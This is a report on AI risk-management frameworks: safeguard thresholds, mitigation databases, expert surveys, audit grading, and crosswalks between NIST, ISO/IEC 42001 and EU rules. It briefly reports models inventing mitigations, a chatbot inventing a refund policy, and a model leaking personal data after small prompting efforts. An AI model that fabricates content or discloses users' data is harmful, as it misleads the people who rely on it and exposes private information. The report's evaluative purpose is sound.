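But the institute switched off the cyber safeguards, so its test measured the models' ability, not what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. A Critical model is fit for release only if its safeguards work, and the published evidence that they do comes mostly from OpenAI. A public test on the same network, with the safeguards on and attackers trying to bypass them, would be more useful for judging the release than another test with them off.

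### Criticism from established risk management

The threshold method leaves open how good a safeguard has to be, and so whether OpenAI's 91.5% is enough. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies lack the rigour of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To decide how good safeguards must be, they propose that a developer first set a risk tolerance, preferably as a number, and then work back from it to the capability threshold and the safeguards.

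These frameworks pair two kinds of measurement. A **key risk indicator** tracks the source of the danger, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory skills. A **key control indicator** tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer decides in advance what level the control indicator must reach if the risk indicator passes a set threshold.

Suppose a developer will tolerate one successful biological attack in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year. (The figures are invented.) Its specialists estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use its model to build a weapon. They also estimate that a model above a certain test score, with no safeguards, would let 2% of the groups succeed:

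20 × 2% = 0.4 attacks a year.

This is 40 times the tolerance, so the safeguards have to stop 97.5% of the groups:

0.4 × 2.5% = 0.01 attacks a year.

The test score is the risk indicator, and the share of groups stopped is the control indicator. The 97.5% applies to groups, each of which may make thousands of attempts, so blocking 97.5% of individual requests would be far too little. If the developer can't reach the required level, it doesn't train or release the model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when changing the plan is easier.

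Nobody knows how many groups would try. If the number were 200 instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.75% of them, and a developer that wanted a lenient answer could choose the lower estimate. Anthropic gives a related reason for its own approach, saying that the field is moving too fast to specify tests and safeguards in detail beforehand. Both points are fair, but a developer that releases a model has in effect already judged that few enough attacks will succeed, and writing down the estimates lets outsiders challenge them.

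The pairing is useful even to a developer that rejects the arithmetic. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra includes several control measurements but not the refusal rate that the model had to reach before release, so a reader can see that 91.5% is better than 59% but can't tell whether 85% would also have passed.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

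The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another, but almost half the available marks are for practices that none of them has fully adopted. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical risk tolerance, a capability threshold for pausing development, and a systematic search for unidentified risks.

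Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a score of 35% doesn't measure how much of its risk a company controls. A company could earn marks for a procedure it never follows and none for a precaution it takes without writing it down. Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both papers, and the scoring uses the same four components as their proposed framework. The low scores therefore partly reflect how far companies are from one group's idea of good practice. Someone who thinks numerical estimates of catastrophic risk are mostly guesswork would give less weight to the criteria that require them, but that wouldn't excuse the missing thresholds for pausing.

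The scores also predate Anthropic's current policy. Version 3 would probably score lower on pausing, because Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, and higher on outside review, which it now requires in some cases. In its rewrite, OpenAI could fill the gap that Astra exposed by stating what safeguards a Critical model needs before another one arrives.

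## A database of 831 mitigations from 13 documents

A developer rewriting its safety framework, or a pharmacy chain choosing safeguards for a chatbot, may want to see what many frameworks recommend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has built a public database for this purpose. In a December 2025 paper, Alexander Saeri and six colleagues explain how they took 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into one scheme. The database is useful for finding measures that a single framework leaves out, but less useful for choosing between them because it doesn't rate how well they work.

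### How the team built it

The team looked for well-known documents from 2023 to 2025 with a structured list of mitigations. They started with documents they already knew, followed up the references, searched for work by prominent authors and organisations, and screened the results informally. They chose NIST's Generative AI Profile, a UK government paper on safety processes for advanced AI, the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a Californian bill, the framework by Campos and colleagues described in the previous section, and eight others.

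This was a quick scan, and another team could reasonably have picked a different 13 documents. All 13 are in English, most come from the US, the UK or the EU, and they mainly address companies that build or deploy the most capable models. The 13 do not include ISO/IEC 42001, OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS, or the Canadian and Chinese frameworks.

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative had planned to have language models do much of the extracting and sorting of mitigations. They tried Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and ChatGPT o3, all from the first half of 2025. The models sometimes missed mitigations, sometimes merged several into one, and occasionally invented mitigations that were not in the document. An invented entry is especially harmful here because a reader would take it for a government's advice. The researchers checked every entry by hand against the documents. The models were more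 useful for suggesting categories, since a person reviewed each suggestion anyway.

Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence comes from a different task. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract companies' responses to AI incidents from news articles. Of 375 sampled statements, 87% were faithful to the article, and most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution. But another language model did the checking, and the 87% figure doesn't account for responses that GPT-5-mini missed. The MIT group has also returned to using models. In *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 large companies, a model coded passages from company documents and people checked every classification.

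The researchers tried grouping the mitigations by stage of risk management, by who acts, by the risk addressed, by stage of the system's life, and by whether the measure changes the technology or people's behaviour. A combination of the last two fitted the most mitigations. After three rounds of revision, they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered 815 of the 831 mitigations.

### What the counts show

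| Category | Entries | Share | Subcategories, with number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing 127; data governance 57; monitoring after deployment 50; incident response 30; access management 23; staged deployment 8 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management 125; board structure 35; safety decision frameworks 31; societal impact assessment 28; environmental impact 11; whistleblowing 10; conflicts of interest 8 |
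| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure 44; system documentation 37; incident reporting 30; governance disclosure 24; outside access to systems 19; user rights 19 |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering 38; security of models and infrastructure 32; content safety 22; model alignment 9 |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | None |

(The transparency subcategories add up to 173, two more than the published total for the category.)

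The counts depend heavily on how each document divides up its advice, so they are weak evidence that testing matters most or that technical measures matter little. NIST's profile spreads its advice on halting a dangerous system over at least five entries, while another document might give the same advice in one sentence and be counted once. NIST's profile supplied 203 entries and the UK paper 170, together 45% of the database. The median document supplied 42, and the Californian bill only ten.

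The number of documents that mention a subcategory is a better guide to how widely people recommend it.

| Subcategory | Entries | Documents, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 11 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Whistleblowing | 10 | 7 |
| Conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |

Data governance has almost six times as many entries as whistleblowing, yet the same number of documents recommend each. Incident reporting has about half as many entries as data governance but appears in four more documents.

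Even the second column overstates the agreement, because the documents draw on one another. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) takes many of its measures from the UK paper and from a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. All three documents are among the 13, so a practice that appears in all of them may have only one origin.

Two of the sources are out of date. The EU has since finalised its Code of Practice. California's governor vetoed the other source, SB 1047, and the state has since passed SB 53. The two supplied only 26 entries, so removing them would hardly change the totals. The outdated entries matter more to someone who looks one up to find out what the law requires.

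A few of the 16 unclassified entries, such as "scalable AI infrastructure", are barely mitigations. Others, such as a safety-first culture, may matter a great deal but are hard to turn into a task that somebody can finish, so any database of separate actions will tend to undercount them.

### One term, several actions

The two largest subcategories, "testing and auditing" and "risk management", account for 30% of the entries, and their meanings are the least settled.

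The MIT AI Risk Initiative found very different actions under risk management, including judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, updating the checks a company makes before it buys generative AI, and using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This engineering method treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for the unsafe instructions that could cause it. It needs trained engineers, whereas a purchasing manager could update the pre-purchase checks in an afternoon.

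The term "red teaming" is used just as loosely. Popchanovska and colleagues use it for structured attacks on an AI system to see how it fails. One measure in Uuk and colleagues' list has an outside firm red-team how a company runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities. At the pharmacy, the first would mean trying to trick the chatbot into giving a wrong dose, and the second would mean checking whether the chain's own tests would have caught that dose. A supplier that promises "red teaming" could mean either, or could mean that two employees spent a morning trying unusual questions. A buyer should ask who did the testing, what they were allowed to try, and what the supplier changed as a result.

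The last question matters because a test doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on its result. Many entries in these two subcategories are only ways to find or assess a risk, as are most of the rows with NIST's confabulation tag.

One action can also fit in two places. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the database's web page, gives filtering as an example of both model safety engineering and content safety. The pharmacy chain would have to look under both for its filter on unlisted doses. No subcategory is named for the chain's other two safeguards, a table of checked doses and a human pharmacist for difficult questions. This is probably because of the choice of documents, since a developer of general-purpose models has no pharmacists to answer questions.

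### Mitigations without a stated risk

Readers worried about a particular risk would rather look up mitigations by risk than by type of action. This is difficult because not all of the 13 documents link mitigations to risks.

| Link between mitigations and risks | Documents | Entries from them |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as NIST's risk tags | 7 | 539 |
| Implicit, where the description mentions a risk | 2 | 221 |
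| None | 4 | 71 |

Almost two thirds of the entries come from documents with explicit links, but the researchers recorded only an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, so readers have to go back to the source to find the links. The links also vary in quality. NIST's confabulation tag, for example, is missing some measures.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's larger database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains such as "false or misleading information". *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) reports that the group has also worked with researchers at Georgetown University to map more than 1,000 laws and policies to these risks.

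The obvious next step is to link the risks to the mitigations, but this work is unfinished. In April 2026 the group released a website that combines its collections, where a visitor can pick a risk and see related incidents and laws on one page. However, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations as still being explored. In February 2026 the mitigation database's page still listed 831 entries from 13 documents. In August the group still called the scheme preliminary.

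The missing link also makes companies harder to judge from outside. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in the public documents they examined. They want companies to state which risks they face and which mitigations address each one. A company that publishes only a list of safeguards can choose ones that have little to do with its most serious risk, and a reader can't easily tell.

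### What experts expect to work

In a guide for AI assistants that use its data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks them to distinguish mitigations from evidence that those mitigations work. There isn't much of this evidence, and most of it is opinion.

Uuk and colleagues made an early attempt to collect such opinion in 2024. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons or discrimination to take a survey, and 76 completed it. The specialists rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks from general-purpose models: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public safety, and discrimination. Agreement was notably high for eight of the measures.

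| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Independent audits of a model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Governance bodies such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
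| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two thirds included independent audits, the most common choice.

These ratings show why the number of database entries is a poor guide to a mitigation's value. Whistleblower protection is among the eight but has only ten entries. Incident reporting, which had the highest range of support, has 30, fewer than a quarter as many as testing and auditing.

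The order within the table means little, because with 76 answers a figure of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample were random, which it wasn't. Only six respondents worked in industry, so few had experience of making such measures work inside a company. The published figures for weapons pool the answers of all 76 respondents, only 12 of whom specialised in weapons.

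Agreement also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose that 90% of experts think one measure would prevent 5% of incidents, that 60% think another would prevent half of them, and that everyone else thinks the measures useless. (These figures are invented.) The first measure wins on agreement, by 90% to 60%. Averaged over all the experts, however, the expected reductions are

0.9 × 5% = 4.5% for the first measure and 0.6 × 50% = 30% for the second.

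The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This let Uuk and colleagues compare the measures without arguing about enforcement. But the experts' comments suggest that enforcing the measures would be difficult. Several warned that a company assessing its own model has a reason to find it safe, and others noted that auditors lack standard methods. The ratings are best read as a list of measures worth testing, and Uuk and colleagues ask for data on incident rates, costs and safety results.

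The developers who would have to carry out such measures are also unsure which ones work. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), researchers asked AI developers in Europe about 19 ways to protect privacy. The developers were generally familiar with them but gave varied answers about which worked best, and often gave no direct answer about which worked least well. The researchers suggest that developers can't easily judge how effective the measures are.

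*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger study that covers mitigation as a whole. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts who took part estimated the harm from 24 risks up to 2030 in two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The study's definition of a catastrophe included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

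| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to neglect safety | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore expect mitigation to remove roughly 40% to 60% of the chance of catastrophe from these risks. Even with mitigation, they put that chance above 10% for five of the 24 risks. The absolute figures need careful interpretation because either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach.

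Readers can't use the study to choose a measure, because the experts never rated measures separately. The researchers described the second scenario briefly, and they acknowledge that each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. They also can't tell whether the risks that fell most are the easiest to reduce or just started highest.

### What happens after an incident

Another way to test a list of mitigations is to compare it with what people do when an AI system fails. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used GPT-5-mini to identify responses in about 6,900 of them and sort these responses into MIT's subcategories, plus nine they added.

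The nine additions accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the collection. That range somewhat overstates the gap in MIT's scheme, because the most common addition, investigating an incident, is close to existing subcategories. Actions by courts, police and regulators are a clearer omission, and they appeared in 34% to 45% of the classified entries. For example, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority.

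MIT's scheme leaves these out because it covers actions that an organisation can plan for itself, and court orders are imposed from outside. The omission still matters for a pharmacy, because the prospect of a lawsuit may do more to make managers fix a chatbot than another entry under risk management. Popchanovska and colleagues also recorded denials, such as a company publicly refusing to act. These appeared in only 3% to 4% of entries, which may understate how often companies fail to act, because those that stay silent rarely make the news.

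News articles cover lawsuits and fines more than unpublicised engineering fixes, so the figures don't show how often companies repair their systems. They also don't show which responses worked. Such actions are hard to sort consistently. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the entries chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81. The MIT team had several people check its own classifications but published no agreement rate, so similar disagreements may affect its counts.

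### From a catalogue to a measurement

A company can know that a framework calls for privacy protection without knowing whether its own system leaks data. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work at the AI auditing firm Eticas, argue that almost all of the 74 or more published lists of AI risks only catalogue the risks. Their own list matches 70 subcategories of risk to 18 frameworks, but the more useful part of the paper takes a single risk through to a grade.

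| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Name the risk | A model reveals personal data |
| Find the frameworks that cover it | Seven, including NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU AI Act |
| Choose a way it could happen | Someone enters an email address, and the model later reveals it to another person |
| Test the model | Ask for the address after showing the model no examples, one example or three examples of a model giving such data away |
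| Measure | It reveals the address in 0%, 51% and 84% of attempts |
| Rate the severity from 0 to 5 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Grade | E, the lowest, taken from the worst result |

Reporting only the 45% average of the three results would hide the most important finding, that the model refused everyone who simply asked but complied with anyone who made a small effort. A deployer that ran only the first test would have concluded that the model was safe.

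Grading by the worst result makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tries. An auditor who used only the first test would have recorded a severity of 1. Two audits are comparable only if both used the same tests, so a customer needs to see the tests as well as the grade.

The example shows that the method can be carried out, but it is not an audit of a system in use. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took the percentages from a published benchmark of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, now many generations old. They call their severity levels a first attempt. They have published the full method only for this risk and keep the settings for the others private. That makes commercial sense for an audit firm, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades for the other risks are reasonable.

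Eticas measured a risk. To measure a mitigation, a company has to run the same test with and without the safeguard. Suppose the pharmacy puts 20,000 old dosing questions to its original chatbot, which gives a dangerously high dose in one of every 2,000 answers. It should get about ten dangerous answers. If it then turns on the dose filter, repeats the questions and gets none, it can be 95% confident that the rate is now below about one in 6,700. That rate is still far from the chief pharmacist's limit, but the result is direct evidence that the filter works. The chain receives 100,000 dosing questions a month, so a week's worth would be enough for the test.

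## Crosswalks that match one framework's clauses to another's

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another, so that a company can see where one piece of evidence might serve both. When the pharmacy chain tests its dose filter, for example, it would like to use the resulting report for every framework it follows. The report is evidence for the NIST framework's Measure 2.6, on safety, and an ISO auditor might accept it for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Singapore and the US published a crosswalk between their own frameworks in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other.

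Crosswalks can save a lot of duplicate work. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for connected vehicles and roads, combines 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework into 12 controls. Under the first control, a company keeps one risk register and uses it as evidence for all three.

This works only if the company writes the register for the strictest of the three. A register of risks to the company's own objectives might pass an ISO audit but would not satisfy Article 9 of the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* proposes recording a separate risk verdict under each framework, so that a system the law classes as high-risk keeps that label even when the company's own measurements look good.

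### NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42001

NIST hosts a table that lists related parts of ISO/IEC 42001 for each of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories.

| NIST subcategory | What the organisation does | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Has a way to decide how much risk management is needed, given its risk tolerance | 6.1.1 (risk criteria and planning), 6.1.2 (assessing risks), 6.1.3 (treating risks) |
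| Govern 1.4 | Sets up its risk management process through transparent policies and procedures | 6.1.2 (assessing risks), 6.1.3 (treating risks), 8.3 (carrying out the treatment plan) |

Govern 1.3 and Govern 1.4 describe different outcomes, but the crosswalk lists ISO clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 for both. Under Govern 1.3, the chain might decide that the chatbot needs thousands of test questions and that a program for summarising meetings needs a one-page check. Under Govern 1.4, it would write down how it assesses and treats risks, in a policy that the people concerned can read. A chain that assessed every system in the same depth could satisfy an ISO auditor on those two clauses without deciding how much work each system needs.

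Clause 6.1.2 appears in nine rows, including those for Measure 1.3, on involving independent assessors, and Manage 2.3, on responding to an unforeseen risk. If a compliance program marked a NIST outcome as met whenever it found evidence for one of the listed clauses, a single risk assessment procedure would be enough to mark all nine outcomes as met.

All 72 subcategories have at least one match, which makes the two documents look closer than they are. For example, Manage 2.4 is about being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The four ISO entries matched to it are on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and responsible design, and none of their titles mentions switching off a system.

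The column heading reads "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001", which means that somebody made the table from the final draft of the standard. ISO normally allows only editorial changes after that stage, so the clause numbers still work. The table has a few slips of its own, however. It lists Govern 5.2 twice with different matches, and it gives the title of B.2.2, the entry on AI policy, as "Customers" in one row. (Codes that begin with B refer to guidance on the Annex A control with the same number.)

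Microsoft made the table, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the page that lists such tables. NIST staff check submissions against a few rules, but a listing doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. NIST has replaced some older tables. In August 2025, for example, it replaced a table based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894 with one that NIST (2025) lists against the published standard. The ISO/IEC 42001 table has had no such revision. Newer tables can also be based on drafts, as the column heading in NIST's (2025) table for ISO/IEC 42005 shows.

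### What "maps to" can mean

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), of NIST's cybersecurity staff, define a vocabulary for such matches in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects. The simplest kind of match, a concept crosswalk, records only that two items are related, as the ISO/IEC 42001 table does.

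A more informative kind of crosswalk uses terms from set theory to describe how two items relate. The last column below adds what each type of relationship means for a company that has met item A and wants to know about item B.

| Type of match | Meaning | What meeting A does for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Meets all of B |
| Superset | A contains everything in B and more | Meets all of B |
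| Subset | B contains everything in A and more | Meets part of B |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, and each has content of its own | Meets part of B |
| No relationship | A and B have nothing in common | Nothing |

Direction matters in the superset and subset rows. In the NIST table, Map 1.5, on setting a risk tolerance, matches only ISO clause 6.1.1, which requires criteria for acceptable risk and a plan for acting on risks. A company that meets the clause has therefore done roughly what Map 1.5 describes, but one that has only written down its risk tolerance still has to plan how it will act on its risks before an ISO audit.

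The type of match also depends on whether the expert compares the wording, the meaning or the result of carrying out each item. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks with almost identical sentences about managing identities, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. With AI frameworks, comparing wording is more likely to overstate than understate how much they share, as it would for ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, which both use the term "risk management".

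When two items differ in kind, Scarfone and colleagues suggest recording how one supports the other. One item may be an example of how to achieve the other, a necessary part of it, or a step that has to come first. The pharmacy's dose filter is an example of how to reduce a safety risk rather than a necessary part of reducing it, because a human pharmacist could do the same job. Setting the acceptance criterion has to come before judging the residual risk.

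Readers can also go wrong by combining two tables. Suppose an ISO clause involves ten tasks. A NIST outcome shares five of them, and an EU requirement shares the other five. Both are correctly matched to the ISO clause, but they have no tasks in common. A company that used one table to go from NIST to ISO and another to go from ISO to the EU would wrongly conclude that its NIST evidence helps with the EU requirement.

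A plain crosswalk still helps readers find where to look, and it is much quicker to make. But Scarfone and colleagues point out that its users have to read both documents to learn how the items are related. They advise anyone making a table to state its purpose, give a reason for each match, and have other experts review a sample before completing the rest.

### The Unified Control Framework

Matching every pair among ten frameworks would take 45 tables, but a company would need only ten if it wrote one set of controls and matched each framework to that set. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) takes this approach with 42 controls. All three authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

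They first compiled 50 risk scenarios of 15 types from MIT's risk repository, the NIST framework and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. A language model, Claude, grouped similar risks and drafted missing ones, and experts reviewed the results. They then wrote at least one control for each risk, more than 100 in total, and merged overlapping controls until 41 remained. Each control addresses about four scenarios on average, though adversarial testing, or red teaming, addresses eight.

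Suppose the company that sells the emergency call program is worried about a scenario called "lack of training data transparency", because nobody can tell which accents its training recordings include. The scenario leads to Control-009, on documentation, under which the company records where its data came from, how the system is designed and how its parts interact. The same file would help the company meet its duty to draw up technical documentation under the EU AI Act, and would also help with ISO/IEC 42001.

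The company would still have to adapt the control, because each law has specific requirements. Eisenberg and colleagues call the tasks for a given case the control's configuration. For instance, they match New York City's law on automated hiring tools to a general control on fairness testing, but the law requires a specific calculation. An employer that ran a different but sensible fairness test could satisfy the control and still break the law.

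To test how much their controls covered, Eisenberg and colleagues summarised Colorado's 2024 AI act as a list of requirements and tried to match each one to a control by hand. They report matches for 13 of 14 requirements, although their own list has only 12. The unmatched requirement was that deployers disclose discrimination they discover, so they added a 42nd control, on incident response, to cover it.

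This is a weak test because the Colorado matches use only ten of the 42 controls and so provide little evidence about the other 32. Control-009 is not among the ten, even though the paper elsewhere names the Colorado act as a law that this control supports. The list instead pairs a developer's duty to supply documentation with a control on sharing documents. A developer that followed only the list would set up a way to share documentation but would have no instruction to write it.

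Eisenberg and colleagues also wrote the controls, summarised the law and judged the matches themselves. They interviewed only co-workers to check the framework. They acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed whether the controls achieve compliance, and that they have no measure of how much each control reduces a risk.

Colorado repealed and replaced its AI act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the old act never took effect and that its narrower successor applies from 1 January 2027. Crosswalks that cover the old act therefore need new Colorado matches, but those built on a common set of controls can keep their matches to every other law.

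*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which promotes a complementary method, calls the Unified Control Framework the most operationally mature of its kind. But the paper warns that a company can match a control to the right regulation while nobody enforces the control.

### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM has used software to connect lists of risks. Its AI Risk Atlas, described by Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), sorts risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, during its operation, in its outputs or outside the technology. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists a further category for risks from agents.

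Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools, stores the Atlas and lists from NIST, OWASP, MIT and others in a knowledge graph, which is a database of items and the links between them. A company that has sorted its risks under one list can look up the related entries in another, and it can also add its own list. The links use a standard format with a field for the type of match, such as exact or broader, so they can hold more information than the NIST table does.

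The Atlas entry for hallucination, for example, links to NIST's confabulation and to "overreliance" in version 1.1 of OWASP's list. Hallucination and confabulation mean much the same thing, but overreliance means believing the false answer. The pharmacy would reduce hallucination by taking doses from a checked table, and overreliance by telling customers to read the leaflet. The version number also matters because the code in that link, LLM09, now refers to a different risk.

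The software links each risk to two kinds of mitigation: detectors, which are programs that run beside an AI system and flag problems such as prompt injection, and actions taken from NIST. If the software relies on NIST's risk tags, a search for confabulation will miss the same safeguards that the pharmacy missed when it filtered NIST's table.

A language model can also read a description of a planned system and suggest which risks apply. This saves time, but Bagehorn and colleagues don't report how often the suggestions or the links are right, and they say people should still check the results for compliance and audit purposes.

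The Atlas is better than the Unified Control Framework for translating between names of risks, and it is easier to update because anyone can propose a link. The Unified Control Framework is more useful to a company that must comply with a particular law and wants a list of tasks.

### How far an ISO certificate goes towards EU compliance

CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025) is the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for the AI Act. An annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which can help a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate judge how much of the work for EN 18286 it has already done. The committee later revised the draft, so a company should use the annex in the final standard, but the draft shows how to read it.

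| Subject | Clause in draft EN 18286 | Clause in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law | 4.4 | No match |
| Documents and records | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| What managers are responsible for | 5 | 5 |
| Plans and objectives | 6 | 6 |
| Resources, skills and communication | 7 | 7 |
| Designing, building and testing the product | 8 | 8 |
| Running the product, suppliers and monitoring after sale | 9 | No match |
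| Reviewing and improving the management system | 10 | 9 and 10 |

The draft's annex for the AI management standard shows two gaps for a certified company to fill, and its similar annex for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, shows the same two. By this measure, a company with either certificate would be about equally close to EU compliance. The clauses match mostly because ISO uses the same chapter structure for all its management standards.

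The two blanks also understate the overlap between the draft and ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 9 of the draft covers suppliers and monitoring after sale, among other subjects, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers and monitoring. The committee compared chapters and left those controls out. It also adapted one passage, on reporting concerns, from ISO/IEC 42001.

The certificate would therefore help the call program's provider with training records, job descriptions, document control and supplier contracts. The provider would still need a strategy for complying with the Act, a plan for monitoring the program once ambulance services use it, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents, such as the death of a caller whom the program ranked too low. The provider can't use the annex to calculate what percentage of the work is done, because a row may represent anything from an afternoon's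 editing to a year's work.

Another, similar-looking annex to the draft matches clauses to articles of the AI Act to show which duties the legal presumption of compliance covers. The match for risk management counts only if the provider's system also complies with Article 9. The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, has no legal effect.

### Checking a comparison table

Before relying on any of these tables, a reader should check which versions of the frameworks it compares, which direction the mapping runs, whether it records how strong each match is, and who made it and what they sell.

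| Comparison | Versions | Direction | Strength of match | Maker, and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-hosted table | NIST framework 1.0; final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST to ISO | Not given | Microsoft: AI products and cloud services |
| Eisenberg and colleagues, Colorado test | Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced | Law to controls | Meant to be enough for compliance | Credo AI: governance software |
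| Bagehorn and colleagues, hallucination entry | OWASP version 1.1 | IBM's risk to other lists | "Related" | IBM: AI models and governance software |
| CEN/CLC JTC 21, ISO annex | October 2025 draft; published ISO/IEC 42001 | EU draft to ISO | Not given | A standards committee whose member bodies sell standards |

Companies that sell governance tools have more practice than most at matching frameworks, and a commercial interest doesn't make a table wrong. But it may affect which way any errors go. A firm that sells certificates gains if a certificate looks close to legal compliance, and a firm that sells software for reconciling frameworks gains if the task looks too large to manage in a spreadsheet.

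The best way to check a crosswalk is to read both texts for the row that matters most. For a company deciding whether a product is safe enough, that might be Manage 1.4, on documenting residual risk. The NIST-hosted table matches it to four ISO entries on impact assessments, technical documents and information for users. It leaves out clause 6.1.3, which requires a designated manager to accept the residual risk. A company that prepared for its ISO audit from that row could reach the audit with the risk fully documented but not accepted by a manager.

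## One hiring tool assessed under several frameworks

The frameworks are easier to compare when one company applies each of them to the same evidence. Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that uses a language model to read CVs and decide which applicants a recruiter will see. The company, the tool and its figures are invented. The company follows the NIST framework, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has customers in the EU and the US.

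Before launch, the company runs the tool on 1,600 old applications for one kind of job. The model shortlists members of group B much less often than members of group A. The company finds that the model marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B and have little to do with this job. It changes the tool so that the model receives each person's total years of experience but no dates, and repeats the test.

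| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 600 | |
| Shortlisted by the first version | 300 (30%) | 126 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Shortlisted by the changed version | 300 (30%) | 155 (25.8%) | 0.86 |

At group A's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 180 people from group B. The first version shortlisted 54 fewer than that, and the changed version 25 fewer. The groups may also differ in relevant experience, so these shortfalls are not counts of people wrongly rejected.

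Whether the changed version is fair enough to sell depends on the acceptance criterion.

| Lowest acceptable ratio | Shortlisted people needed from group B | First version (126) | Changed version (155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 144 | Fails | Passes |
| 0.90 | 162 | Fails | Fails |

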